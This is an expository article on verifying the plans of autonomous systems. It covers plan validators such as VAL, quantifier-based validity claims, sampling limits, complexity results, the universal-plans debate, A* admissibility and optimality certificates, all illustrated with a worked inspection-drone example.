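# Verifying that the plans of autonomous systems remain valid: checks before and during execution, and their limits

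## Plans, models and what makes a plan valid

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes descriptions of the current situation and the desired one, along with a list of the actions a machine can perform, and computes which actions to perform and in what order. Engineers use such programs in space missions, search and rescue, and logistics.

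Many autonomous machines work without a plan. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which copes with a reasonable range of floors because its designer thought about them beforehand, but may stop working properly on a slippery one. Planning becomes worthwhile when tasks and surroundings vary more than a designer can foresee. Pinto makes the same distinction in *An Open and Modular Architecture for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. If the designers know both the environment and the goals, they can program a set of responses and guarantee how the system will behave. Otherwise, the system has to work out its own course of action while it operates. This creates a verification problem, because nobody can review a plan at design time if it does not exist yet, but someone still has to show that it will work and that it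 is safe.

### States, actions and goals

A *state* describes the world at one moment as a list of variables and their values. For an inspection drone that has to photograph a tower and return to its base, three variables are enough: its location (base or tower), its battery charge (100 units at the start) and whether the photograph exists.

An *action* changes the state. Its *precondition* is what must hold for the action to be executable with its stated effects. Its *effects* are the new values it gives to some variables; the rest stay the same. Flying to the tower requires the drone to be at base with at least 30 units of charge; afterwards the drone is at the tower with 30 units fewer. Taking the photograph requires the drone to be at the tower and uses 10 units. Flying back requires it to be at the tower and uses another 30. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the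 photograph exists and the drone is at base. The drone must also land with at least 20 units in reserve. This is a *hard constraint*, a rule that no acceptable plan may break.

In the general form given by Ghallab and colleagues, a planning domain consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a prediction function γ and a cost function. Here γ(s, a) is the state the model predicts after action a in state s, and it is defined only if s satisfies the precondition of a. The cost function assigns each action a number, which may represent money, time, energy or any other quantity to be minimized. A *plan*, in the simplest case, is a finite sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. More elaborate plans branch, with different continuations for different observations.

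The simple case relies on the classical assumptions: nothing changes unless the system acts, the model does not represent time explicitly, and each action has exactly one outcome, which the model predicts with certainty. Real environments rarely meet these assumptions. Ghallab and colleagues argue that the resulting errors may be acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences, and that richer models can be much harder to build and reason with. The assumptions may be good enough for a drone flying over a field, but probably not for one flying over a crowd, where an error could have severe consequences.

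### The parts of a planning system

*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) divides a typical planning system into six parts. The *domain model* describes the actions, with their preconditions, effects and, where relevant, costs. The *problem* specifies a start state and a goal. The *planner* is a program that takes both and returns a *plan*. An *executive* carries out the plan, and a *monitor* tracks its execution.

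Pinto's architecture shows how the last two work in practice. The component that executes the plan marks each action as idle, executing, done or failed. Before requesting an action, it should check whether the system's current knowledge implies the action's precondition. After the action finishes, it should check whether the intended effect came about.

The planner has no contact with the world and works only from the domain model and the problem, so errors in either carry over into the plan. According to Shrinah and Eder, an error in the domain model can prevent the planner from finding any plan. It can also produce a plan that fails when the executive runs it or, worse, one that runs smoothly but does harm.

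### Checking a plan step by step

A plan is valid if every action's precondition holds when its turn comes, the plan breaks no hard constraint on the way, and the goal holds at the end. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, express the core of this as a short recursive definition. With hard constraints added, and for a start state that breaks none of them, it becomes:

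- Valid(s, ⟨⟩) holds if s satisfies the goal. Here ⟨⟩ is the empty plan.
- Valid(s, ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩) holds if s satisfies the precondition of a₁, the state γ(s, a₁) breaks no hard constraint, and Valid(γ(s, a₁), ⟨a₂, …, aₙ⟩) holds.

The second line removes the first action, computes the next state and applies the same test to the rest of the plan. After n rounds no actions are left, and the first line determines whether the plan is valid. The computation for the drone is as follows.

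| Action | Precondition | Location afterwards | Battery afterwards | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | base | 100 | no |
| Fly to the tower | at base, at least 30 units: holds | tower | 70 | no |
| Take the photograph | at the tower, at least 10 units: holds | tower | 60 | yes |
| Fly back | at the tower, at least 30 units: holds | base | 30 | yes |

The drone ends at base with the photograph and 30 units, 10 more than the reserve, so the plan is valid. A plan that takes the photograph first fails at once, since the drone is not at the tower. A plan that takes three photographs fails in a less obvious way. Every precondition holds and the drone reaches its goal, but it lands with 10 units and breaks the hard constraint. (A modeller could get the same result by requiring at least 50 units for the flight back, 30 to spend and 20 to keep. Whether a rule sits in a precondition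 or stands on its own is often a matter of taste.)

A program that carries out this check is a *plan validator*. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the best known, VAL. They first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it had to check several thousand plans from the competing planners. VAL reads one or more plans, along with a domain model and a problem written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation used across the field. It then steps through each plan from the start state, much as the table does.

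When a precondition fails, VAL can also report what would have to be different. Howey and colleagues give the example of a large factory machine whose start action has a complicated precondition. The plan fails only because no action switches the machine on first, and VAL identifies the one missing fact, that the machine is on. VAL does not in general say which action would make that fact true, because finding a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

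### Why the check is cheap

To check a plan, a validator tests each action's precondition, updates the state and checks the hard constraints after each action, and tests the goal once at the end. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Finding a plan can take much more work, because a planner may have to consider many sequences of actions, while the validator checks only one. If ten actions are applicable at every step, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty actions. Good planners avoid examining most of them, but Ghallab and colleagues note that the space they search can be exponentially large.

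Measured times support this. Abdulaziz and Lammich ran VAL on plans from 27 competition domains, and the slowest check it completed took about 0.63 seconds. That figure makes VAL look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out the 111 instances on which VAL crashed. Their own validator checked more of the plans, taking at most five seconds for each. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the work to plans whose actions take time and may overlap, and no plan in its tests took more than a second to check.

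Validation is harder when quantities change continuously during an action. A battery that must stay above a threshold has to do so at every instant of the flight. If the charge falls in a straight line, as the drone's does in this simple model, checking the two ends is enough, but a curve can drop below the threshold between them. Howey and colleagues mention a condition of the form t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. A validator has to establish whether such a curve crosses zero anywhere in the interval, which they call non-trivial in general even for polynomials. They encountered this problem while working on operations planning for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from sunlight while several activities drained it. VAL's documentation, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For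 PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists an option for conditions that are too complex to verify. With this option, VAL assumes that they hold and continues, so the plan is valid only subject to those assumptions.

Validators can also contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Koller argue that a validator should be a simple program, easier for people to inspect than the planner and so less likely to be wrong. VAL had grown too complicated to meet that standard well. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it could confuse two different facts whose object names run together into the same letters. For example, an action that required a relation P between objects called OA and OB would pass if the state contained P between O and AOB. They used this bug, which the competition problems had never exposed, to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. They then developed a validator with a machine-checked proof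 of correctness.

### What there is to verify

A validator checks a single plan. To decide whether to trust an autonomous system, one could also check its domain model, planner or execution, but a proof about one of the four does not replace a proof about another.

Verifying the **domain model** means showing that every plan it permits has some property, such as never taking the drone below its reserve. This covers far more plans than checking them one at a time. The usual tool is model checking, an automatic search through all the states that a model can reach. Shrinah and Eder point out that the existing methods all need a particular start state and a finite set of objects, and their own method also fixes the goal, which limits what the result covers. Verifying the model also doesn't establish whether it describes the real drone.

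Proofs about a planner usually show that it returns only valid plans (soundness) and, for some planners, that it returns a plan with the lowest total cost (optimality). Ghallab and colleagues describe the standard search algorithm A*, which returns an optimal plan provided that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Such a proof covers only the algorithm, so the program that implements it may still contain bugs and the domain model may still be wrong. Howey and colleagues add that a soundness proof depends on how its authors interpret the planning language, so two planners may each be provably sound and still disagree about whether a given plan is valid.

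If a **single plan** passes the check, it does not matter whether it came from a proven algorithm, a buggy one or a person. But the result holds only for one start state and one goal. If the drone takes off tomorrow with 85 units, the same three actions bring it home with 15, and yesterday's check no longer shows that the plan is valid.

Only checking the **execution** includes the world itself in the comparison. The monitor detects that the drone has reached the tower and that the battery is at 70. However, the results apply only to this flight, depend on the sensors, and sometimes arrive too late to help. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish the states that a model predicts from the states that a system observes, and note that an observed state is the system's information at that moment, which may be out of date or inaccurate.

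### Valid in the model, wrong in the world

In engineering, *verification* means checking whether a thing meets its specification, while *validation* means checking whether the specification, or the model, fits the real need and the real world. Despite its name, a plan validator such as VAL does verification, because it compares a plan with a domain model and does not assess the model itself.

Ghallab and colleagues say that each state in a good model should correspond to a situation that can occur in the environment, and each action to an activity. Whenever the model allows an action in some state, performing the activity in the corresponding situation must lead to the situation that the model predicts. If this always held, a plan that is valid in the model would work in the world. They concede that it is not always feasible to build a model that fully meets this requirement, and that a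 planning domain is necessarily an imperfect approximation that trades accuracy against speed of computation and ease of understanding.

The 30 units listed in the drone's table for the flight back are a prediction. If a headwind pushes the real figure above 40, the drone lands with less than its reserve. Every line of the validity check would still be correct, and repeating the check would not reveal the problem, because the headwind is not among the variables. Ghallab and colleagues write that in environments where outside events are hard to predict, plans "should be expected to fail if carried out blindly until the end".

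### Where the difficulty comes from

Checking whether a plan is valid seems to take only subtraction in the drone example. It becomes hard for systems that make their own plans, largely because of how they arrive at a plan and what the plan relies on.

The planners considered here look for the valid plan with the lowest cost, so the cost function determines what the machine will do. Ghallab and colleagues illustrate the difference between a valid plan and an optimal one with a robot that has to get from one loading dock to another. It can drive there directly, or it can pick up a container and put it down again before driving there. Both plans are valid, but only the first is optimal. Stepping through a plan shows whether it is valid, but whether it is optimal also depends on every other valid plan, and Pinto observes that testing this may mean running the planner again. Designers also cannot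 easily predict from a cost function which plan it will produce. A new start state, a new goal or a small change in one number can give a different plan the lowest cost, possibly one that nobody has examined.

The other difficulty lies in the *capabilities*, the things the system can do, which the domain model represents as actions. Each precondition is somebody's statement about when a piece of machinery works. A validator tests whether the stated preconditions hold, but it cannot detect a missing one. If the drone's camera also needs daylight and the model omits this, a plan that uses the camera at midnight still passes. These models are also meant to leave things out. In an example from Ghallab and colleagues, somebody planning to fetch a book thinks about where the book is and whether a hand is free to take it, but leaves the space for fingers beside the book for later, since there is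 usually enough.

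## Validity under every condition and for every goal

The drone's three-action plan passed its check for one start state and one goal, in still air. Whoever approves the drone will want to know whether its plans are valid under all conditions. "Valid under all conditions" can mean several things, and proving one does not prove the others.

### Three claims with different quantifiers

The earlier test Valid(s, π) assumed a fixed goal and left out the environment. Let Valid(s, π, g, e) mean that plan π, started in state s, is valid for goal g when the environment behaves in way e. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

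One possible meaning is that a single plan works from every start state in some set:

∃π ∀s: Valid(s, π, g, e)

The plan comes first in the formula, so it cannot depend on the start state. The drone's plan uses 70 units of charge and must leave 20, so it is valid from every starting charge between 90 and 100.

Another meaning is that a single plan works whatever the environment does:

∃π ∀e: Valid(s, π, g, e)

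Suppose one photograph per flight may come out blurred. Flying out, taking two photographs and flying back uses 80 units of battery and leaves exactly 20 when the drone lands, so this plan is valid. If any number of photographs may be blurred, no plan is valid, because the battery allows only two. Validity therefore depends on which behaviours e covers, and someone has to specify them. Platform-aware mission planning uses a claim of this form, in which e also covers how the machine's own hardware behaves.

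The third claim is about the planner:

∀s ∀g ∃π: Valid(s, π, g, e)

The plan now comes last in the formula, so it may be different for every state and goal. But the formula means only that valid plans exist. The planner also has to find them, and for some combinations of state and goal there is no valid plan. A more careful requirement is that for every state and goal, the planner returns a valid plan if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. This adds completeness (the planner never reports failure when a valid plan exists) to soundness. A planner can be sound without being complete. Gu (2022), in *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, developed two ways of planning missions for the vehicles in an autonomous quarry. The method based on graph search is sound and complete but does not scale to large numbers of vehicles. The method based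 on learning can handle more vehicles and is still sound, but it is not complete.

The order of the quantifiers matters. If one plan works from every state, then every state has a plan that works, but the converse is false. Suppose the drone may start at base or at the tower, fully charged either way. Flying out, taking the photograph and flying back is a valid plan from base, and the last two actions alone are a valid plan from the tower. But no single sequence works from both, because every possible first action fails from one of them. Flying out requires the drone to be at base, and the other two actions require it to be at the tower.

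The same mistake is possible with the environment. If a planner must commit to a plan before the weather is known, the requirement is ∀s ∀g ∃π ∀e, so the same plan has to work for every course of the weather. Swapping the last two quantifiers lets the planner pick a different plan for each course of the weather, as though it had a perfect forecast. A test campaign that gives the planner the true wind before each simulated flight supports only this weaker claim.

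Systems that observe as they go fall between these two cases. The drone can look at its first photograph and take another only if the first is blurred, so on a good day it lands with 30 units instead of 20. Here the quantifiers alternate: there is a first action such that, for every observation, there is a second action, and so on. Ghallab and colleagues represent such plans as policies, which assign actions to states. They distinguish safe solutions, where the goal remains reachable whatever happens, from safe acyclic ones, which also never revisit a state. A drone with an unlimited battery that retried until it had a sharp photograph would have a safe solution, but not an acyclic one.

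### How much wind the plan tolerates

Suppose that wind multiplies the energy of both flights by a factor k, so that each takes 30k units. The photograph still takes 10. The plan is valid only while

100 − 10 − 60k ≥ 20,

that is, up to k = 7/6, or about 1.17. There are infinitely many wind strengths below that limit, yet one check covers them all, because in this model a larger k always leaves less charge. If the plan passes at 7/6, it passes at everything lower.

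Such shortcuts depend on knowing which case is worst. If the outward flight has factor k₁ and the return flight k₂, the condition becomes k₁ + k₂ ≤ 7/3. A headwind on the way out may be a tailwind on the way back, so the strongest wind is not necessarily the most dangerous.

Combining two correct results can also give a wrong one. With a starting charge of c, the condition is c − 10 − 60k ≥ 20. The plan is valid in still air from every charge of at least 90, and from a full charge in every wind up to k = 7/6. But a drone that takes off with 90 units in a wind of k = 1.1 lands with 14, less than the required 20. Each result covers changes in only one quantity, with the other at its best value. To show that the plan is valid when both change, a check has to vary them together.

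Above 7/6, no plan for this goal is valid, because any plan must include a flight each way and at least one photograph. The planner should then report failure. No planner could meet a requirement to always return a valid plan.

### Counting the cases

Wind is a single number with a known worst case. Yes-or-no conditions are often less obliging. Suppose that the drone's start state includes 20 of them, such as whether the camera is warm or a landing pad is free, and that operators can choose among 50 goals. If the conditions are independent, there are 2²⁰ × 50 = 52,428,800 combinations of start state and goal. At 10 milliseconds each, checking one plan for every combination takes about six days, not counting the time to compute the plans. (At the 0.63 seconds of VAL's slowest check, it would take about a year.)

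Six days is tolerable, but ten more conditions would multiply the number of cases by 1,024 and increase the time to about 17 years. Because the checks are independent, 1,024 computers could bring the time back to six days, but another ten conditions would multiply it by 1,024 again. Goal-constrained model checking avoids the factor of 50 by fixing the goal.

This arithmetic holds only if every combination needs its own check, which is often not the case. If the colour of the landing pad appears in no precondition, one check can cover both of its values. In the wind example, one check covered a whole range of numbers. If we have found no such structure to use, we need the full number of checks.

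### What failure-free sampling can show

An engineer who cannot check every case can draw some at random. Suppose that a fraction p of the cases fail. The chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the cases fail. Up to about 52,000 of the 52,428,800 cases could therefore still fail. Ruling out even a single failing case with the same confidence takes about 157 million draws, three times the number of cases, or 95% of the cases if the engineer never draws the same one twice. Sampling can support the claim that most cases pass, but it is a poor way to establish that all of them do.

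The rule also assumes that the draws resemble the conditions the drone will meet in use. If operators fly mostly in bad weather but the sample is mostly good weather, the 0.1% figure does not apply to their flights.

Field experience has the same limits. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vehicle required to have fewer than one accident per million hours. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this requirement takes three million hours without an accident, about 342 years for one vehicle or four months of continuous driving for a thousand. Leahy and colleagues object that such a trial means putting unverified systems into service for a long time in order to verify them. The system also has to stay the same throughout. IDA, a research organisation that works for the US government, points out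 that some autonomous systems may modify their own logic by learning after deployment, and in that case the early hours are evidence only about an earlier version of the system.

### Finding a plan and checking one

Faster computers extend the limits but do not remove them. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need in the worst case grows with the size of the input. Bylander (1994) classified classical planning in this way. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) classified planning without observation, where the system does not know its start state and learns nothing while acting, and Rintanen (2004) classified planning under partial observation. Helmert (2002) studied planning with numeric variables. The table compares their results with the complexity of checking an existing plan.

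| Setting | Deciding whether a valid plan exists | Checking a given plan |
|---|---|---|
| One known start state, certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | proportional to the plan's length |
| Many possible start states, no observation | EXPSPACE-complete | coNP-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, partial observation | 2-EXPTIME-complete | coNP-complete, if the plan lists all its branches |
| Numeric variables without limits | undecidable in general | arithmetic, one action at a time |

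PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, though this may take exponential time. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. Lack of information makes planning harder because the planner must track sets of states instead of single states. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ states, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of them.

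The check in the top row takes little computation relative to the length of the plan, but Jonsson and Backstrom note in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that a plan may be exponentially long compared with the domain model. For example, a plan that makes a row of n switches count in binary from all off to all on needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

Checking a fixed plan over many start states is sometimes easy too. If each condition may be true or false independently and the effects of actions do not depend on the conditions, one pass through the plan is enough, because an action that needs an unknown condition fails in some start state unless an earlier action has settled it. Checking becomes hard when effects depend on the state, or when a logical formula determines which start states are possible. A plan can then compute the value of any logical formula step by step, so checking that it is valid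 from every start state amounts to checking that the formula is true under every assignment, which is coNP-complete. A single start state from which the plan fails is a short, easily checked proof that the plan is invalid, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof of validity for every valid plan. For a branching plan, the proof of invalidity must also include a series of outcomes.

Two numeric variables are enough to imitate any computer program if actions can raise them, lower them and test them for zero, and if they have no upper limit. Deciding whether a plan exists then amounts to deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. This result does not apply to the drone's battery as long as the model counts the charge in whole units between 0 and 100, because there are then finitely many states. Verification may also be undecidable for models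 of continuous movement, as it was for the vehicle models in Gu's dissertation, which mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Gu replaced them with a discrete-time model that covers every behaviour of the original and possibly some extra ones. If the replacement passes, so does the original, but a failure may be a false alarm.

These results all concern the worst case, and planners solve many large problems in practice. The results rule out a general method that is always fast or, with unlimited numeric variables, one that always gives an answer.

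### The dispute over universal plans

One way to avoid planning during operation is to work out the right response to every state beforehand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed doing this automatically. His planner receives a goal but no start state, and produces a *universal plan*, which prescribes reactions for whatever situations may arise. The robot observes the world, takes the prescribed action and observes again. In terms of quantifiers, there is one plan u such that, for every state, following u from that state leads to the goal if the goal can still be reached.

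Schoppers's benchmark problem was to have a robot stack three blocks on a table within reach of a mischievous baby. In his later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, the baby may flatten towers, snatch blocks out of the robot's hand and throw them at it. The robot may not touch the baby, snatch blocks back or keep anything out of the baby's reach. A fixed sequence of actions is nearly useless here. With a universal plan, the robot continues from wherever the blocks are after each interruption, because the plan doesn't assume any particular course of events.

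Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that universal plans are too big to store. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if the only choice in each situation is whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that can be built from a given number of two-input logic gates, and concluded that most universal plans need on the order of 2ⁿ gates. That is about a million gates for 20 sensors, which is no obstacle today, but about 10¹⁸ for 60 sensors. In his example, a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and sensors that report only whether a given block is clear do not help much.

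*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989) answers that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and that real tasks are not arbitrary. It argues that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because vision would take computation exponential in the number of pixels. Chapman's program Blockhead copies stacks of lettered blocks. It handles 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates. It keeps markers on the few blocks that matter at the moment and ignores nearly everything else. When it has to dig out a block, it moves the blocks on top to the table, regardless of which blocks they are.

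Blockhead is good evidence that a structured task can have a small controller. It is weaker evidence against Ginsberg's claim, because its 152 gates do not include the visual system, which finds the blocks and remembers where the markers are. Chapman acknowledged that the internals of that system were unrealistic and that it had direct access to the program's data about the blocks. Blockhead also has a memory, so it is not a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, because such a plan must always respond the same way to the same sensor readings.

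Schoppers offered a different defense of his approach in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), describing a universal plan as a store of prepared reactions that uses more space to respond faster. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he added that a universal plan for N blocks grows only as N³, although there are about Nᴺ states. For nine blocks, the plan size is 729, up to a constant factor, compared with about 387 million states. The plan is smaller because its rules use variables, so one rule about "the block on top" replaces a separate rule for each block.

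Jonsson and Backstrom found that neither Ginsberg nor Schoppers had settled the matter formally, so they defined universal plans more tightly. Under their definition, a universal plan for a given goal prescribes only executable actions, signals success exactly when the goal holds, and may signal that it cannot handle a state. They also ask that it reach the goal in a finite number of steps from every state with a solution. They proved that for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can do this with polynomial bounds on both its size and its response time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most theorists believe the complexity classes in that hierarchy are distinct. The proof encodes a well-known hard problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas, in the start state. A universal plan within those bounds would solve this problem efficiently enough to collapse the hierarchy.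 The result holds even when no action ever undoes anything, and it still holds if plans use variables of the kind Schoppers used.

Giving up either requirement makes the problem easy. A huge decision tree responds fast, and a small program can do the job slowly by computing a shortest plan from the current state, carrying out its first action and starting again. The plan must be a shortest one, because replanning with plans that are merely valid can go on forever. Jonsson and Backstrom describe a planner that always returns valid plans, but whose plans always begin by flipping a switch. A system that replans after every action would keep flipping the switch and never reach the goal.

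This is consistent with Schoppers's figure for blocks, since plans for a convenient family of problems can be small even if the proof holds for the worst family. Ginsberg objected to trying to prepare for everything, but not to preparing for likely contingencies. He concluded that a system must either be able to replan when something sufficiently unexpected happens or be permanently limited in what it can do.

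### Goals left open at design time

A universal plan deals with unknown states, but Schoppers's planner still needs to be given the goal. With 50 goals, designers could in principle prepare 50 universal plans. But Pinto considers systems whose users can set goals that nobody listed in advance. If a goal can require each of the drone's 20 conditions to be true, require it to be false or leave it open, there are 3²⁰ possible goals, about 3.5 billion. Checking every goal from each of the 2²⁰ start states, at 10 milliseconds per check, would take more than a million years.

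Most of this difficulty disappears at run time. Once the operator has entered a goal and the drone has read its sensors, s and g have definite values, so the system can check the one plan it is about to use for that state and goal, instead of for every state and goal. Pinto therefore treats analysis and verification at run time as an essential function of such systems.

The plan must still be valid for every k that may occur during the flight, because the drone can measure the wind at take-off but does not yet know what it will do on the way back. A check at run time also does not create a valid plan when none exists. If the drone is already at the tower when the operator changes the goal, and no plan for the new goal passes, it still has to get home. Someone therefore has to establish before take-off that the drone can get home from every state it may reach.

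## Showing that a plan is optimal

Checking that the drone can get home tests whether a plan is valid. If the planner is meant to minimize energy use, the plan must also use no more energy than any other valid plan. Suppose the domain model includes a second route out to the tower, along a road, that takes 35 units of energy instead of 30. A plan that flies out along the road, takes the photograph and flies straight back uses 75 units and lands with 25. VAL would accept this plan although it is not optimal, because every precondition holds and the reserve is intact. Monitoring the flight would not reveal the problem either, because it measures only the energy that this plan uses.

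A single valid plan with a lower cost is enough to disprove optimality, but proving that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every such plan, which is as hard in the worst case as planning itself. Any classical planning problem can be given an extra action that achieves the goal immediately at an enormous cost. The plan consisting of that action alone is optimal exactly when the original problem has no valid plan. A method for testing its optimality would therefore also decide whether the original problem has a valid plan, which is PSPACE-complete.

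The organizers of the International Planning Competition have faced this difficulty since 2004, when they introduced a track for optimal planners. According to *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023), they computed optimal plans in advance with domain-specific solvers or worked out lower bounds on plan cost by hand. Neither approach works for a problem that nobody has seen before.

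### Lower bounds

A *lower bound* is a number that no valid plan's cost can fall below. A valid plan whose cost equals the lower bound is optimal.

In every valid plan, the drone has to reach the tower, which takes at least 30 units, take a photograph, which takes 10, and return, which takes 30. No valid plan can therefore take fewer than 70 units. The original three-action plan takes 70, so it is optimal, and we can prove this without listing any of the alternatives.

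Counting only the two flights gives a lower bound of 60. This bound is also correct, but it shows only that the plan is within 10 units of the optimum. Correct lower bounds are easy to find, since zero always works if costs are never negative. It is harder to find one equal to the plan's cost, which is needed to prove the plan optimal.

Many lower bounds come from ignoring part of the problem. Dropping a precondition or a constraint keeps every valid plan valid, so the minimum cost for the simplified problem is never higher than for the real one. The bound of 70 comes from ignoring the battery's capacity. A bound for one state can also be derived from bounds for the states that follow it. In an example from Mugdan and colleagues, a state that does not satisfy the goal has two possible actions, with costs of 6 and 4. Reaching the goal costs at least 2 more after the first action and at least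 5 more after the second, so any plan from this state costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5.

### What A* needs from its heuristic

The A* algorithm applies this reasoning to every state it reaches. It gives each state s the number

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path to s found so far and h(s), the *heuristic*, is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly removes the one with the smallest f and adds the states that follow from it. When the state it removes satisfies the goal, it stops and returns the path.

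A* returns an optimal plan if its heuristic h is *admissible*, meaning that h never exceeds the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a given state. Suppose A* removes a goal state with cost C from the list. Every state still on the list has an f of at least C, and because h never overestimates, no plan that continues from one of them can cost less than C. Any plan with a lower cost would have to pass through one of those states, so none exists.

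If the drone flies straight to the tower, it uses 30 units and needs another 40 to finish, so f is 70. For the road, f is 35 + 40 = 75. A* follows the direct route and returns the 70-unit plan. If the heuristic instead overestimates the 40 units remaining after the direct flight as 50, f for that route rises to 80. A* then explores the road first, reaches the goal using 75 units and stops. The plan it returns is valid but wastes 5 units.

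Tests on examples cannot establish admissibility, because it has to hold in every state of every problem. One can prove it by showing that the heuristic is zero in every goal state and that no action reduces it by more than that action's cost. The estimate then falls to zero by the end of any plan, and its total drop is at most the plan's cost, so the estimate at the start cannot exceed that cost.

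In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write heuristics for 13 planning domains, along with proofs that they meet these two conditions. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the proofs. In one of the domains, Miconic, a lift delivers passengers. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard and one for each other floor the lift still has to visit. With two passengers waiting, one aboard and three other floors to visit, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 + 3 = 8. Each action costs one and reduces the count by at most one.

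With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without machine-checked guarantees, solved 272. The proofs hold only under assumptions about the tasks, such as where passengers can be at the start. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search, and it rejected three tasks that did not meet them. Pereira and colleagues note that the guarantee also relies on parts that the proofs do not cover, including Lean's compiler and the program that reads the PDDL files.

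### Certificates of optimality

One can check each of a planner's answers instead of proving properties of the planner itself. A *certifying* planner outputs a plan and a *certificate*, a machine-readable proof that no valid plan costs less. An independent program checks the proof, so a bug in the planner cannot make a suboptimal plan pass.

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, divide the checking between two programs. A plan validator such as VAL confirms that the plan is valid and computes its cost, B. An optimality verifier then uses the certificate to confirm that no plan costs less than B. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a cost at which the system might reach it, and contains proofs of three statements:

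- The set contains the start state with cost 0.
- If a pair is in the set and an action is executable in its state, the set also contains the resulting state with the new total cost, as long as that total is below B.
- The set contains no goal state with a cost below B.

The first two statements imply that the set includes everything the system can reach for less than B, and the third implies that nothing in the set satisfies the goal.

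For the drone, B is 70 and the set needs only four lines.

| Situation | Costs in the set |
|---|---|
| At base, no photograph | 0 or more |
| At the tower, no photograph | 30 or more |
| At the tower, with photograph | 40 or more |
| At base, with photograph | 70 or more |

The drone starts in the first line at cost 0. Flying out adds 30 (or 35 by the road) and leads to the second line, the photograph adds 10 and leads to the third, and flying back adds 30 and leads to the fourth. Every other step, such as taking another photograph or flying back without one, also ends inside the set. The goal appears only in the last line, at a cost of 70 or more. The table ignores the battery level, so it includes situations that the drone can never reach, such as being at the tower after using 500 units. These extra situations do no harm, because they can only make the third statement harder to prove.

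Certificates for competition problems are much larger. Mugdan and colleagues measured what it takes to produce and check them, using their own, earlier format. They ran A* on 1,827 tasks with the blind heuristic, which is always zero, and with h-max, which estimates the cost of achieving the most costly goal condition, assuming that actions never undo anything. They allowed 30 minutes for each run and another four hours for each check.

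| Heuristic | Tasks solved without certificates | Certificates produced | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| h-max | 793 | 652 | 558 |

Producing certificates made the planners about ten times slower on average. All the losses in the table came from time or memory limits, and no completed check found a false claim of optimality. The h-max certificates are harder to verify because they need a separate proof for each state that A* left unexplored due to its estimate.

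Mugdan and colleagues also tried rewriting each task so that a plan had to cost less than the claimed optimum, and then proving that the new task had no solution. The proof can take far more work than finding the plan. If a task consists of switching on n lights with n switches, A* with a good heuristic explores only n states to find an optimal plan. The rewritten task has 2ⁿ − 1 reachable states, over a million for 20 lights, and the search has to explore nearly all of them. The verifier also doesn't check the rewriting, so a bug there would go unnoticed.

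Dold and colleagues argue that their format slows A* down by at most a constant factor, though they base this on an analysis of the algorithm, not on timings. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, used AI models to write a machine-checked proof that the format is sound, meaning that a correct certificate rules out lower-cost plans. However, a format that gave every optimal plan a short, easily checked certificate would make NP equal to PSPACE, because testing optimality is PSPACE-hard. Few theorists expect the two to be equal.

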